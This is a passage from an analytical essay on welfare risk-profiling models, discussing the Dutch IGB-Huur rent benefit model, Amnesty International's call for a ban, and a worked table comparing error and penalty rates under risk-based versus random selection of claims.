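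Public approval has its own weaknesses. Most voters do not claim the benefit in question, and a majority may support intrusive checks on an unpopular minority. The released Dutch notes mention that even after the benefits scandal, there was a recent parliamentary motion against ruling out risk-based checks in advance. Approval also becomes outdated each time a self-learning model is substantially retrained. Elected bodies could approve limits on the model's data, error rates and consequences, and require a new vote if the model exceeded them.

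IGB-Huur met part of Green's standard. The agency tested its criteria, removed most of them and published its reasons. But parliament received the final letter less than two weeks before the model went into use, and the letter contained no request for approval. The agency also measured how often selected cases led to corrections but not how often reviewers made mistakes, so it had much better evidence for the selection than for the human supervision.

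### Amnesty's objection and the argument from volume

Amnesty International goes further than Green and recommends that states prohibit risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration. For other fields it proposes safeguards such as transparency and redress. It does not call for a ban in tax, so a government that followed this advice could score tax returns but not benefit claims.

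Risk profiling is open to objection even when the data are correct, because it selects people mainly for resembling others who broke a rule, without concrete evidence about their own conduct. Amnesty argues that data about people always reflect the social conditions and institutions that produced them, so technical corrections cannot remove all bias. Governments also choose what to predict, and a model designed to find social security fraud directs suspicion at people who need social security, even if its predictions are accurate. Amnesty also says that fraud risk is very hard to measure and that governments have published little evidence that such systems work.

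Agencies answer that they cannot check everyone. Six million Dutch households receive benefits, and the government expected to pay more than eight million separate benefits in 2026, according to Inspectie belastingen, toeslagen en douane's *Aanvragen van Toeslagen*. Doing nothing can also harm claimants, because errors that nobody catches early can, according to the finance ministry's notes, become large repayments later.

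An office with too many cases to check has to select some of them, but it can do so at random. To defend using a risk model instead, the office has to show that the model finds enough additional errors to justify the unequal burden it creates. The evidence that such models find more errors is mixed. DWP's advances model does better than random selection, judging by its reviewers' verdicts, but Amsterdam's model hardly outperformed caseworkers in Lighthouse Reports' analysis.

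Amnesty's argument is strongest against a model that selects a young migrant mother because of a combination of characteristics she cannot change. It is weaker against IGB-Huur's ownership criterion, which concerns a condition of the benefit itself. Selection is also easier to justify when it leads to a short telephone call while payments continue than when it leads to a suspension, although even a call can feel like an accusation to someone the office keeps selecting. If an office cannot prevent selection from causing serious harm to people with correct claims, the case for a ban is much stronger.

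### Random selection and its costs

Random selection gives every claimant the same chance of review. It uses no profile, so nobody can learn which characteristics to avoid. The table uses the earlier example, in which 5% of all claims and 30% of flagged claims are wrong. In the table, reviewers catch 90% of errors and judge 5% of correct claims to be wrong.

| Per 1,000 reviews | Risk model | Random selection |
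|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims under review | 300 | 50 |
| Correct claims under review | 700 | 950 |
| Wrong claims caught | 270 | 45 |
| Correct claimants penalised | 35 | 48 |
| Share of penalties that fall on correct claimants | 11% | 51% |

In the last row, where claims are selected at random, the office would need 6,000 reviews to catch 270 wrong claims and would penalise about 285 correct claimants. Random selection brings in so many correct claims that even fairly careful reviewers would impose about half of their penalties on people who had done nothing wrong. It therefore requires better reviewers than a good risk model does, and it does not equalise reviewers' mistakes between groups.

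An office could use most of its reviews for claims with a specific discrepancy and the rest for a random sample. This would avoid general profiles and, if the discrepancies were informative, find more errors than random selection alone, but it would miss fraud that leaves no mismatch in the records. The office would also have to check whether bad data produced more discrepancies for some groups than for others.

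The Dutch reviewers reported that many tenants misunderstood "service costs" on the rent benefit application, and the second pilot used three rules to find the resulting mistakes. A clearer question on the form could prevent some of these mistakes without anyone having to select or review a claim.
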